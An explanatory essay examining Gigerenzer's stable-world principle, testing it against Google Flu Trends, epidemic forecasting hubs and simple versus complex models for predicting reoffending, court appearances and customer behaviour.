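# Gigerenzer's stable-world principle: when simple rules and human judgment beat complex algorithms

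## What is the stable-world principle, and what does it rest on?

According to the stable-world principle, complex algorithms, including artificial intelligence, excel in well-defined situations that stay the same, while simple rules and human judgment do better where the future can differ from the past. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist and director emeritus at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, set out the principle in his 2022 book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*. He has spent about five decades studying how people decide when short of information or time.

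Much of Gigerenzer's work concerns heuristics, which are simple rules that use little information and ignore the rest. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) gives the example of a baseball outfielder who runs so that his angle of gaze to the ball stays constant. This takes him to where the ball comes down without his estimating its speed, its spin or the wind, but the rule works only once the ball is high in the air. Gigerenzer calls this fit between a rule and its environment ecological rationality, and he uses the same term for the study of which rules work where. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024) recounts, from his own side, his long quarrel with the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky over whether heuristics are mainly a source of error or often the sensible response to an uncertain world.

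### Risk, uncertainty and small worlds

The principle draws on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight made in 1921 between risk, where a person can know every outcome and its probability, and uncertainty, where some outcomes or probabilities are impossible to know in advance. A roulette player faces risk, since he can list the pockets of the wheel and work out the odds of each. A firm launching a new product faces uncertainty, since it cannot list everything its customers and rivals might do or assign each possibility a probability. The economist Milton Friedman thought the distinction invalid, because one may treat people as if they gave a probability to every conceivable event.

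The principle also rests on the idea of a "small world", which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1954. In a small world, the decision maker knows every possible future state and every consequence. A lottery is a small world, but planning a picnic is a large one because things can go wrong that nobody thought to list. Savage built the standard theory of rational choice, in which a person weights the value of each consequence by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. Yet Savage thought it "ridiculous" to apply that theory even to a picnic, as Gigerenzer (2023) points out in *Psychological AI*.

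Savage said the same of chess. The rules of chess are fixed and nothing unforeseen can enter the game, but no person or machine can calculate the best line of play. Gigerenzer classes such problems separately, as intractable. His example is finding the shortest round trip through 61 towns, for which there are more possible routes than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. Yet chess is also his standard example of a world in which algorithms win. AI's success therefore apparently depends on whether the rules stay fixed long enough for a machine to benefit from calculation and past games, rather than on whether anyone can compute the optimal answer.

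### The principle and its three claims

Gigerenzer says complex algorithms "work best in well-defined, stable situations" with large amounts of data, while human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty, however much data there is. Chess, Go, astronomy and routine industrial tasks are stable in this sense. The book classes hiring, criminal courts, epidemics and the search for a partner as uncertain. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, he drew a practical conclusion, "Keep your fingers off," about software that predicts reoffending.

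Dating illustrates his point. A matching algorithm needs as input whether a client wants someone similar or complementary, and how much each trait matters. Forbes (2024), in a journal review of *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, adds that people often meet others to find out what they like. The tastes the algorithm relies on are still forming while it runs.

Another warning in the book is the "Russian Tank Fallacy", which the publisher, Penguin Random House, mentions in connection with self-driving cars. The name recalls an old story among computer scientists, which has several versions and may be a legend. In the story, researchers train a neural network to spot tanks in photographs. It does very well on their pictures but badly on new ones, because it has learned to recognize the lighting or the quality of the photographs instead of the tanks. Gigerenzer gives a related example in a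 piece for the analytics company Fractal, where he says an image network can mistake a picture of only horizontal yellow stripes for a school bus.

In the tank story, the tanks never changed, but a cue matched the right answer only in one collection of pictures. Testing on held-back pictures from that collection would not have exposed the mistake, because they share the flaw. Only an out-of-population test, which uses cases from a different time or place than the training data, would have exposed it. Gigerenzer regards this as the only real test of prediction.

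The principle bundles together three claims that need separate evidence:

- (a) Complex algorithms need stability and much data.
- (b) Under uncertainty, simple, transparent rules predict as well as complex ones or better.
- (c) Under uncertainty, people judge better than machines.

"Transparent" here means that users can understand, memorize, teach and apply a model. The workings of a black box, by contrast, are secret or too complex for its users to follow. The book's version of claim (b), quoted in Forbes, is fairly modest. It says that under uncertainty, transparent algorithms are "often as accurate as black-box algorithms". Claim (c) is in the subtitle, *Why Human Intelligence Still Beats Algorithms*. The principle as worded does not quite support claim (c), because it describes what human intelligence evolved for, and a species can evolve for a task and still do it worse than a machine.

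### Why a simpler rule can predict better

The case for claim (b) starts from a piece of standard statistics. Suppose that the quantity y follows a true pattern h(x) plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ². A method fits a curve f(x) to a sample of observations. A different sample would have given a somewhat different curve; let m(x) be the average of the curves over all samples of that size. The expected squared error on a new observation is then

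E[(y − f(x))²] = (m(x) − h(x))² + E[(f(x) − m(x))²] + σ²

or, in words, bias squared plus variance plus noise. To derive it, write y − f as (h − m) + (m − f) + noise, square the sum and average over samples. The cross terms vanish, because f averages out to m and the new noise is independent of the old sample. Bias is a method's systematic miss. Variance is its sensitivity to the particular sample that it happened to see. A flexible method has little bias, but it bends towards the accidents of its sample, which is what statisticians call overfitting.

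Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's mean daily temperatures in 2000. They drew random samples of 30 observations and fitted polynomials to them, from straight lines up to degree-12 curves with thirteen adjustable coefficients. The higher the degree, the better the curve fitted the 30 observations. But the error on new observations fell only until degree 4, a curve with five coefficients, and then rose.

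Nobody knows London's true temperature curve, so they repeated the exercise for an invented town whose temperatures followed a known cubic pattern plus noise. This let them measure bias and variance separately. With 30 observations, a degree-2 curve predicted better than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve can reproduce a cubic and is therefore unbiased. The degree-2 curve stays biased however many observations it gets.

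A textbook formula shows how much this depends on sample size. For a least-squares curve with k coefficients and n independent observations, the variance term averages kσ²/n across the observed points (it is usually larger between and beyond them). With 30 observations, this is 0.37σ² for degree 10 and 0.10σ² for degree 2, so the simpler curve predicts better if its squared bias is below about 0.27σ². With 300 observations, that threshold falls to 0.027σ², and a model with the wrong shape will usually predict worse than the more flexible one.

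Simplicity doesn't guarantee better predictions, then, even with small samples. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested this with take-the-best, a heuristic for guessing which of two things is larger, such as two cities. The user checks the clues in order of how often each has proved right and decides on the first one that tells the two apart. They compared it with a more laborious version that also accounts for how the clues depend on one another. Take-the-best predicted better in one artificial environment and worse in another, and variance accounted for nearly all of the difference in both.

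### Small samples and changing worlds

The pattern in the temperature example is stable throughout, and the complicated curve loses only because 30 observations are too few. The example supports the part of claim (a) about needing a lot of data, but it isn't evidence about stability, since collecting more data would solve the problem.

Change causes a different kind of error. Suppose the pattern shifts from h to another function g after fitting. With unlimited old data, a flexible method learns h exactly, so its expected squared error on new cases is (h − g)² + σ², which more old data cannot reduce. This is roughly what happened to Google Flu Trends, Google's attempt to track influenza from search queries, when swine flu arrived out of season in 2009.

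When the world changes, relying on recent data helps, but simplicity alone does not. The average of the past ten years is about as simple as a forecast can be, and it becomes outdated as fast as any neural network. A complex model can also rely on recent data if someone refits it to the last few weeks or months. But that is a small sample, and in small samples variance is the main danger. The two arguments therefore support each other, because change reduces the amount of useful data, which puts complex models at a disadvantage.

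Investment is a good example. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize in economics for a method of choosing the best mix of assets from their past returns and the way those returns move together. For his own retirement savings, he split the money equally, a rule known as 1/N. The financial economists Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal later compared 1/N with 14 optimizing models on seven investment problems, giving the models ten years of data to learn from. None of the models consistently beat 1/N. The economists estimated that the models would need about 250 years of data to beat it with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50. The complex method would win in a market that stayed the same for that long, but real markets are unlikely to do so.

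None of this establishes claim (c), that people judge better than machines. The arguments concern formulas, and a computer can split a sum into equal shares as well as a person can. Claim (c) would need evidence that people, left to themselves, pick good rules and apply them consistently. Gigerenzer cites studies in which firefighters, soldiers and handball players did well by taking the first option that came to mind, but those studies compared this with longer deliberation, not with a machine. In a case from his own 2023 article, a rule using only a defendant's age and earlier missed court dates matched complex models at predicting who would fail to appear in court. It also outperformed professional judges, so claim (b) held but claim (c) failed. In a note in the book excerpt reprinted by Rowe (2025) in *FROM THE PAGE*, Gigerenzer quotes Kahneman's advice to "replace humans by algorithms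 whenever possible" as an example of what he opposes. Yet a reader could accept everything Gigerenzer has shown about simple rules and still follow that advice by using simple algorithms.

The book's reviewers have tended to treat the two claims as one. In a well-informed and favourable review for a journal of financial research, Forbes concludes that the uncertainty of economic and social life favours human heuristics over AI models. Most of his examples, however, are formulas, such as Allan Lichtman's method of forecasting US presidential elections by counting answers to yes-or-no questions. He rightly cautions that somebody must still decide what counts as a "serious" contest for the nomination. The inputs to a transparent rule can thus involve a good deal of hidden judgment, and human skill may have a more secure role there than the one claim (c) gives it. Publishers Weekly's review,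 *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), found the reassurance "plausible" and the case against unconditional trust in complex algorithms solid.

### Can anyone recognize a stable world in advance?

The principle assumes that people can tell a stable situation from an unstable one before they act, and perhaps they cannot. The essayist Nassim Taleb describes a turkey that is fed every morning and grows more confident with each meal, so it is most confident the day before it is slaughtered. Its past experience would look the same whether its world was stable or about to change. If people can identify a situation as unstable only after a model has failed, the principle can explain failures but not predict them. A defender could also explain away any surprising success of AI by saying that the situation must have been stable.

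The boundary between stable and unstable problems is unclear in medicine. Library Journal's summary of *How To Stay Smart in a Smart World* lists health data analysis, along with chess and astronomy, among the things AI does well. Yet Gigerenzer also uses cancer survival as a case for simple rules. When researchers trained models on one group of patients and applied them to another, giving every predictor the same weight worked as well as two standard statistical methods that estimate the weights.

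One of Gigerenzer's answers is a thought experiment. A parent must choose whether a child will swim in the river or climb trees. Among many hundreds of children, there has been one accident in the river and a dozen falls from trees. Yesterday a crocodile ate a neighbour's child in the river. Even with that case added, the tally makes the river look safer. But a sensible parent would choose the trees, because the crocodile is good reason to think that the river has changed. If the neighbour had instead said that her new Volvo broke down, the old statistics on Volvos would still be worth trusting. People can tell the two cases apart because they know about causes, and they can do so before more failures occur.

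Research on ecological rationality adds conditions that one can check beforehand. Giving all clues equal weight tends to beat regression when the outcome is only moderately predictable (the best linear model explains half the variation or less), when there are at most ten cases per clue, and when the clues overlap. Equal weighting is also a reasonable default for someone who knows too little about the environment to check these conditions. Researchers can also say where a heuristic ought to fail. For German students, picking the disease they have heard of is a poor way to guess which of two is more common, because they know of cholera and leprosy, which have almost disappeared from Germany. Thorsten Pachur and Ralph Hertwig found that students often overrode the rule in such cases.

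These answers seem to meet about half of the objection. Sample size, noise and overlap among clues govern variance, and all three can be measured. A coming break in the pattern can't be measured in the same way, so anticipating one depends on someone's knowledge of the subject. The principle's defenders can still use it to make forecasts, provided that they sort the cases into stable and unstable before the results are in.

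### Changing the world or changing the algorithm

If AI needs a stable world, people can get more out of it by making their surroundings and behaviour more predictable. Gigerenzer calls this the adapt-to-AI principle. He told Fractal that driverless cars will come to restricted areas, and that humans may eventually lose the right to drive. The quiz show *Jeopardy!* provides a smaller example. When IBM's Watson beat two human champions, the match left out certain kinds of question that Watson was unlikely to answer correctly, according to Publishers Weekly's account of the book.

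Stability is therefore partly a matter of choice, and AI can come to work in more settings without any improvement in AI itself. In *Deploying AI in Uncertain Environments* (2025), Elliott considers whether this should happen in public services. He looks for uncertainty in the official who uses a system, the person it is about, the physical setting and the social setting, and asks in each case whether anyone ought to remove it. Legal systems, for example, keep some rules vague on purpose so that judges can respond to circumstances and changing norms. Elliott uses the term "stability dilemma" for the conflict between the repeatable decisions that AI needs and the variation that good government needs.

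The alternative is to change the algorithm instead of the world. Gigerenzer uses "psychological AI" to mean algorithms built from findings about how people decide, intended for ill-defined and unstable problems. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, who wanted to make computers intelligent by programming them with the heuristics of human experts. In 1958 Simon predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue won mostly by speed of calculation, with some tuning by chess experts. Gigerenzer thinks Simon had a good method but tried it on the wrong kind of problem, since a stable game rewards calculation. His own demonstrations are a flu forecast that uses a single number and the two-input rule for court appearances. Success in such cases would support claim (b) but would not support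 claim (c), because once a programmer has written down the rule that people use, a machine can apply it too, without getting tired.

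## Did one data point track the flu better than Google's big data?

Gigerenzer's single-number flu forecast was a response to Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate influenza from web searches. In the United States, nearly 3,000 healthcare providers report every week how many of their patients have flu-like symptoms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, publishes the percentage of patients with these symptoms on the Friday after the week ends. Google hoped to estimate this figure sooner, because people who fall ill often look up their symptoms before the CDC publishes it.

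### How Google Flu Trends worked and failed

Google's engineers began with 50 million search queries and looked for those whose frequency had risen and fallen with the CDC's figures. *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an excerpt from Gigerenzer's book in Behavioral Scientist, reports that they tried 450 million models before settling on a secret one with 45 queries. They fitted this model, a weighted sum, to data from 2003 to 2007. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) report that its weekly estimates for the following year had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official ones. But they point out that correlation is a lenient measure. Forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15, although each is too low by 10.

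Swine flu arrived out of season in the spring of 2009. Google's model had been trained on years when flu was common in winter and rare in summer, and it missed the first wave. Google then enlarged the model to about 160 variables. The new version followed the second wave more closely, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. But it put the peak of the 2012–13 season three weeks late, and between August 2011 and September 2013 it overestimated flu-related doctor visits in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than half. The engineers asked "is our model too simple?" and revised it again in 2013 and 2014. Google closed the service in 2015.

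Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, judged that the large errors were "largely avoidable". They gave two likely causes. One was "big data hubris", in that the engineers had chosen to leave the CDC's earlier reports and the usual seasonal pattern out of the model. The other was "algorithm dynamics", meaning that Google kept modifying its search engine, which changed the data the model ran on. The same team noted in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that an overestimate one week made one the next week more likely, so anyone who compared the estimates with the CDC's reports could have corrected part of the error.

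Gigerenzer puts more weight on changes in the flu and in why people searched for it. Swine flu had different symptoms from earlier strains and infected more young people, and many users searched for it out of curiosity after seeing the news. He thinks any algorithm that relied on years of old data would have done badly. If Lazer and colleagues are right, this particular model failed largely because nobody used its past errors to correct it.

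### Last week's number

Gigerenzer and three colleagues tested Google's model against what they call the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's proportion of flu-related doctor visits will equal last week's. If o(t) is the CDC's figure for week t and p(t) the prediction, the rule is

p(t) = o(t−1)

They derive the rule from psychology. The philosopher Thomas Brown observed in the early 1800s that recent experiences come to mind more easily than distant ones, and later research suggests that people rely on recent experiences alone mainly when circumstances are changing. Forecasters have long used the same rule under the names "naive forecast" and "random walk".

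The test covered every week for which Google's estimates exist, from March 2007 to August 2015. Flu accounted for 1.8% of doctor visits in an average week. The mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points for the rule and 0.38 for Google Flu Trends, and the rule was closer in most weeks in each of the country's ten regions. Swine flu does not explain the gap, since the errors are 0.19 and 0.38 without the period before Google's first update.

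However, an equally simple rule did very badly. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues predicted each week from the same week of the previous year, the error was 0.73, nearly twice Google's.

The researchers also tested a linear regression on the same data point, o(t−1), re-estimating its two coefficients every week. It did as well as the rule, so the advantage over Google seems to come more from the data point than from having no coefficients to estimate. One would expect this with several hundred weeks of data, because estimating two coefficients then adds very little variance.

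The headline figures also use the CDC's final numbers, which nobody had at the time. Providers often report late, and the CDC revises its figures for weeks afterwards. Using the final numbers favoured the rule, because the rule copies the latest official figure and Google's model did not use one. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues reran the comparison with first-release figures, the errors were 0.27 for the rule, 0.24 for the regression and 0.42 for Google. Google's error rose too, perhaps because first releases are missing for several summers, when there is little flu. The rule still beat Google comfortably, but it now lost to the regression.

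More awkwardly, the rule depends on the official report that Google built its system to anticipate. The CDC publishes each week's figure on the Friday of the following week, so anyone using the rule on a Tuesday would have had to rely on a figure two weeks old, whereas Google updated its estimate daily. Google also published estimates for individual US states. These had large errors, but the public could not have used the rule instead, because no official state rates were public until the 2017–18 season.

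### Simplicity or adaptability?

Jennifer Castle, an econometrician at Oxford, wrote one of the commentaries invited by the journal that published the flu paper. In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Castle (2021) argues that the rule wins because it adapts quickly, and that Katsikopoulos and colleagues mistook this for a benefit of simplicity. She analyzes a series whose average level shifts without the forecaster noticing. An example with invented numbers shows how this works.

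Suppose that a weekly series tends to return halfway to an average of 2:

y(t) = 2 + ½(y(t−1) − 2) + ε(t)

where ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². As long as this holds, the best forecast is 2 + ½(y(t−1) − 2). It misses only by the noise, so its error variance is σ². The recency rule ignores the pull towards 2, and its error is ε(t) − ½(y(t−1) − 2). The series itself has a variance of σ²/(1 − ¼), or 4σ²/3, so the rule's error variance is σ² + ¼(4σ²/3), which also comes to 4σ²/3. The rule's error variance is thus a third higher than the model's. Castle says that relying on the last value doubles the error variance, which is right for a series with no memory, where each week is a fresh draw around the average.

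Now the level jumps to 5, and the series starts returning to 5 instead of 2. Neither method predicts the jump. A week later the last value is about 5. The old model, fitted to a series that returns to 2, forecasts 3.5, while the rule forecasts 5, which is right on average. The model's forecasts will stay 1.5 too low on average until someone re-estimates it. Its mean squared error is now σ² + 2.25, against 4σ²/3 for the rule, so the rule does better if σ² is below 6.75. With more noise, the outdated model still forecasts better, even after the jump.

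The losing model in this example has only two coefficients and was exactly correct before the jump. It loses because it keeps returning to an old average. Castle concludes that forecasters should ask whether a model can adapt to shifts, and she thinks large models can. She also denies that big data must lead to overfitting. With 10,000 irrelevant candidate variables and a significance threshold of 0.0001, a forecaster would keep only one on average.

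Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, answer that cutting 50 million search terms down to 45 did not save Google Flu Trends, and that no significance threshold can deal with an unexpected shock. That is true, but they seem to concede much of Castle's case, since she also separates overfitting from failures caused by unforeseen events. They call for systematic research on how adaptability relates to simplicity. They see adaptability as a property of a single model, and ecological rationality as choosing the right model for a situation.

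### What the rule cannot do

Castle also objects that the rule cannot forecast an epidemic that is growing exponentially. If cases double every week, its forecast will be half the true figure every week. Moss, in *Commentary on "Transparent modeling of influenza incidence"*, adds that one week's notice is too short for planning a response to an outbreak. Health officials also need to compare the effects of different policies, such as how an epidemic would develop with and without masks, and a rule that repeats the last figure gives the same forecast for both.

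Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, object to the design of the test. It used one kind of data from one country, gave point forecasts without uncertainty ranges, and left out the standard epidemic models, which divide a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. It also left out ensembles, which combine several models' forecasts and had already outperformed individual models for flu. They also question the bias-variance explanation, because some very large neural networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict new data well.

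In their reply, Katsikopoulos and colleagues accept the case for ranges of uncertainty and for wider comparisons. They answer the complaint about growth with a small extension of the rule, which the forecaster Kesten Green had proposed independently:

p(t) = o(t−1) + a(o(t−1) − o(t−2))

The second term carries forward a fraction a of the latest change. Setting a to 0 gives the recency heuristic, and setting it to 1 means assuming that the latest change will repeat in full. They estimated a as 0.44 from data for 2004 to 2007 and then applied the formula to the original test period. The formula improved only slightly on the recency heuristic. The choice of a hardly mattered, because every value from 0 to 1 gave a mean absolute error between 0.172 and 0.198. The extension has little downside and makes the rule somewhat better at following an upswing, but it still forecasts only one week ahead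 and can't be used to compare policies.

### Was the fault in the data or the model?

Several teams have added search data to official flu figures, and on the whole this has improved the estimates, which suggests that the fault did not lie in search data as such. *The Parable of Google Flu* had already combined Google's estimates with lagged CDC data. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* describes a model that constantly updates the relationship between current flu levels, past levels and Google's estimates. Its error on new weeks was 16.0% to 52.7% lower than a model using past flu levels alone, depending on the length of the training period.

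The ARGO model (AutoRegression with Google search information) takes the same approach further. As *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance* explains, it combines search data with recent and seasonal flu figures and recalibrates its weights every week, using the previous two years of data. The official figures limit how much a burst of searches made out of curiosity can inflate the estimate. Ning, Yang and Kou (2019) built a version for US regions in *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data*. Between 2009 and 2018, its error was 30% lower than that of the best alternative they tested.

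The most direct evidence on Google's own model comes from *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019). Kandula and Shaman corrected Google's published estimates with a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, using Google's recent estimates and recent official figures as they stood at the time. Excluding the 2012–13 season, when Google's estimates were far off, the correction cut the mean squared error by 44%, from 0.382 to 0.215. A conventional forecast from the official figures alone had an error of 0.301, so Google's estimates contained useful information.

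In 2012–13, the season they left out, the correction cut Google's error by 89%, which shows that the worst failures were avoidable, as Lazer and colleagues had said. But the corrected estimates still had an error of 0.617, against 0.431 for the forecast that ignored Google. The search data improved the forecast in four seasons and made it worse in the one when search behaviour differed most from the past. This gives some support to Gigerenzer's warning about unstable behaviour, although a forecaster who used both sources and corrected the estimates weekly would still have done better in most years than one who ignored Google.

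Better data may matter more than the choice of method. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, tried adding three data sources to its flu models for the 2024–25 season. Data on emergency department visits improved the forecasts more than wastewater measurements or Google's data on symptom searches did.

### Larger tests

Google Flu Trends was a single, poor model, so broader contests better show how often a simple rule wins. In the M competitions, forecasters submit methods for predicting large collections of time series. Simple methods were competitive for many years, but a hybrid of a neural network and a classical smoothing method won M4 in 2018, and machine learning took the top places in M5, on Walmart's sales, in 2020. Many of the leading M4 entries trained one model on many series at once, which lets a complex model learn from far more data than any one series contains.

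The largest tests for epidemics are the forecasting hubs that the CDC coordinates. Teams submit forecasts every week, before anyone knows the outcome. In the COVID-19 hub, they forecast hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. They must give a range of possible values, and the scoring penalizes both inaccurate forecasts and badly judged uncertainty. The hubs compare every model with a baseline that carries the last observed value forward and puts a range around it. This baseline is the recency heuristic with the uncertainty that Ben Taieb and Taylor wanted, and it is surprisingly hard to beat. In the flu hub, only six of 23 models beat it in the 2021–22 season, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23.

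Flu in 2021–22 was returning after the pandemic had disrupted its usual pattern, so under the stable-world principle, complex models should have struggled that year and recovered afterwards. Two seasons are too few to establish this, and the set of teams also changed. Over a longer period, *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than machine learning and epidemic models in the earlier seasons, when the target was doctor visits, but not consistently in the later ones, when it was hospital admissions. Ensembles performed better overall. An ensemble of a dozen models is hard to memorize or teach, so its success counts against claim (b) to the extent that the claim is about transparent rules.

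Google returned to epidemic forecasting in 2025 with a system that writes forecasting software. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, had a language model write a program, ran it, scored its forecasts and asked for a better version. A search procedure decided which versions to develop further. They repeated this for each forecasting period of the 2024–25 COVID-19 season, choosing a program by its results over the previous six weeks. The system's average score was 26 (lower is better), against 29 for the hub's ensemble, which was better than any single team. In a separate three-week test, 14 of the system's strategies beat the ensemble, while nine of its models and three of the hub's own submissions failed to beat the baseline. The successful hybrids drew most often on two modest models, one based on historical averages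 for the time of year and the other on recent values.

The 2024–25 comparison had the same flaw as the original flu test. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) showed that Google's programs had used revised hospital figures, while the hub's teams had only the figures available at the time. The two scored equally well where the latest figure was later revised by 1% or less, but Google's score was 31% better where the revision was more than a quarter. Bracher and Funk conclude that the leak accounts for virtually the whole advantage, although matching the ensemble was still impressive.

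Google's researchers then entered the hubs in real time, when nobody can use later revisions to the data. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, combined many AI-written models into an ensemble and submitted its forecasts throughout the 2025–26 season. The ensemble ranked first for all three diseases: flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infections. Bracher and Funk caution that relative performance can vary considerably from season to season. Still, a complex system won a true out-of-population test in one of Gigerenzer's own examples of an uncertain world.

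## Do simple, transparent rules predict people's behaviour as well as black boxes do?

Human behaviour is one of Gigerenzer's main examples of an unstable world. He argues that simple algorithms using a few cues typically predict behaviour as well as complex ones do, with less data. If he is right, a court or a company can usually choose a rule that everyone can understand without losing accuracy.

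### The right to understand a model

Katsikopoulos and colleagues call transparency a "protected value". They argue that in a democracy, both the people who use a model and the people it affects have a right to know why it produced its result. Whether a model is transparent depends on the audience. Even a regression with a few variables may not be transparent. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite studies in which economists misread regression weights and physicians rejected such models because they did not understand them.

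Eric Loomis denied taking part in a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin but pleaded guilty to lesser charges, including trying to flee a traffic officer. COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk of reoffending, rated him high, and the court consulted it before sentencing him to six years in prison. He could not inspect the formula because it was a trade secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected his appeal, holding that he would have received the same sentence without the score, but it required a written disclaimer on future COMPAS reports. Katsikopoulos and Canellas, in *Decoding human behavior with big data*, reasonably ask what the score had added to the decision.

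COMPAS draws on more than 130 inputs, and outsiders do not know whether it just adds them up or does something more complex. Complexity calls for a simpler model, but secrecy does not. Publishing the formula would have let Loomis's lawyers check it, even if nobody could memorize it.

Most work on "explainable AI" keeps the complex model and adds something to interpret it, such as a second model that imitates the first or a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced the result. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that such an explanation cannot be fully faithful, because one that matched the original in every case could replace it. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases misdescribes the other 10%, and a defendant assessed with the model cannot tell whether his case is among them. She would build an understandable model from the start. Gigerenzer agrees, and wants developers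 to use the simple model as a benchmark and adopt a complex one only if it is substantially more accurate.

Gigerenzer cites a review of 97 comparisons between simple and complex forecasting methods, in which complexity raised the error by 27% on average. That average rules out the general trade-off between transparency and accuracy that many engineers assume, but it doesn't show which method will predict better in a particular case. A widely circulated diagram from DARPA, the US military's research agency, shows accuracy rising as models become harder to interpret, but Gigerenzer points out that its axes have no numbers and that it seems not to be based on any data.

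### Which customers will come back?

Shops and airlines rarely learn when a customer has left for good. Managers at an airline and a clothing firm treated customers as lost if they had bought nothing for nine months, and otherwise expected them to buy again. Wübben and von Wangenheim (2008) compared this "hiatus rule" with a standard statistical model, the Pareto/NBD, using records of at least 2,330 customers per firm over at least 18 months.

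The model assumes that each customer buys at random, at a steady personal rate, until an unobserved moment when they stop for good. Buying and dropout rates vary between customers, and the researchers estimated how they vary from the first half of the data. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that the rule was wrong in 23% of cases at the airline, compared with 27% for the model, and in 17% of cases at the clothing firm, compared with 25% for the model. The two tied at an online CD retailer. Managers had chosen the nine-month cutoff from experience, so nothing in the rule had to be estimated from the data.

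Gigerenzer reports that in a later study of 27 retail businesses, the hiatus rule, which uses only recency, predicted purchases as accurately as logistic regression and random forests. However, *A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts* found that versions of the statistical model beat heuristics at identifying active customers, predicting how much each would buy and picking out the best customers.

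A broader test, described by Katsikopoulos and Canellas, had similar results. It compared two kinds of simple rule with CART, a standard method for growing decision trees from data, on 64 classification problems. Tallying counts the cues for and against, while a fast-and-frugal tree is a short series of questions that allows a decision after any of them. Both had an average error of 20.9%, against 20.4% for CART. CART did better on easy problems and the simple rules on hard ones. But CART's designers also wanted readable models, so nearly matching it is a weaker result than matching a black box.

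An earlier 1999 book by Gigerenzer and his colleagues compared take-the-best with other methods on 20 data sets. The economist Jason Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group’s Simple Heuristics*, notes that take-the-best was right on 71% of new cases and regression on 68%. But regression had received only the direction of each cue, and when it could use the actual numbers, the two tied at 76%. Bayesian networks, a more demanding method, beat take-the-best by three percentage points. The small size of the data sets favoured take-the-best, as only two had more than 100 examples.

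### Who will reoffend or miss a court date?

COMPAS has predicted rearrest little or no better than much simpler methods. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed 400 people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants in Broward County, Florida. Each participant judged 50 defendants from their sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. The participants correctly predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years about 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using only age and the number of earlier convictions did as well as COMPAS.

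Rudin and her colleagues went further with CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), a method that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. It minimizes

training error + λ × number of rules

where λ is a penalty for length. If λ is 0.01, for example, an extra rule must correct at least 1% of the training cases to be worth including. "Certifiably optimal" means that the computer proves that no other list built from the same candidate conditions has a lower total on the training data. It doesn't guarantee the best predictions of new cases. For the Broward County data, CORELS produced this list:

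- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

A man of 22 with two prior offences is too old for the first rule, but the second applies, so the list predicts an arrest. If he were 24 with the same record, it would predict none. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, and his lawyer can see that the prediction would change if he were two years older, and can challenge the cut-off or check the count of offences.

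None of these methods predicts rearrest very well. About 48% of the defendants were arrested again, so predicting "no arrest" every time would be right in 52% of cases. Simple and complex models may perform equally well here mainly because the records contain little more useful information. That still supports Gigerenzer's practical complaint, since a court gains nothing from the extra inputs and the secrecy. The news organization ProPublica found in 2016 that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants than white defendants as future offenders, although the company that sold it disputed the analysis. A short rule based on prior offences could have the same fault, because policing affects who acquires a record, but outsiders could test it more easily.

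Gigerenzer's own example is the two-input rule for court appearances. It starts from memory research, which found that people who read rounded numbers in a news article later recalled the quantities more accurately than people who read exact ones. Jongbin Jung and colleagues applied rounding to prediction in three steps. They selected the most useful features one at a time, fitted a regression that penalizes large weights, and rounded the weights to small whole numbers. From 165,000 criminal cases with 64 features each, the procedure kept two features and gave these points:

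| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 18 to 20 | 3 |
| Age 21 to 30 | 2 |
| Age 31 to 50 | 1 |
| One earlier failure to appear | 2 |
| Two or more earlier failures | 3 |

With a threshold of 3.5, a 25-year-old who has never missed a date scores 2, and the rule recommends release. One missed date would raise the score to 4, and the rule would recommend bail. Defendants over 50 can score at most 3, so the rule recommends release however many dates they have missed. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 would change the recommendation to bail for those who score 3, but it would do the same for every defendant aged 18 to 20 who has never missed a date. Judges could debate that choice without training in statistics.

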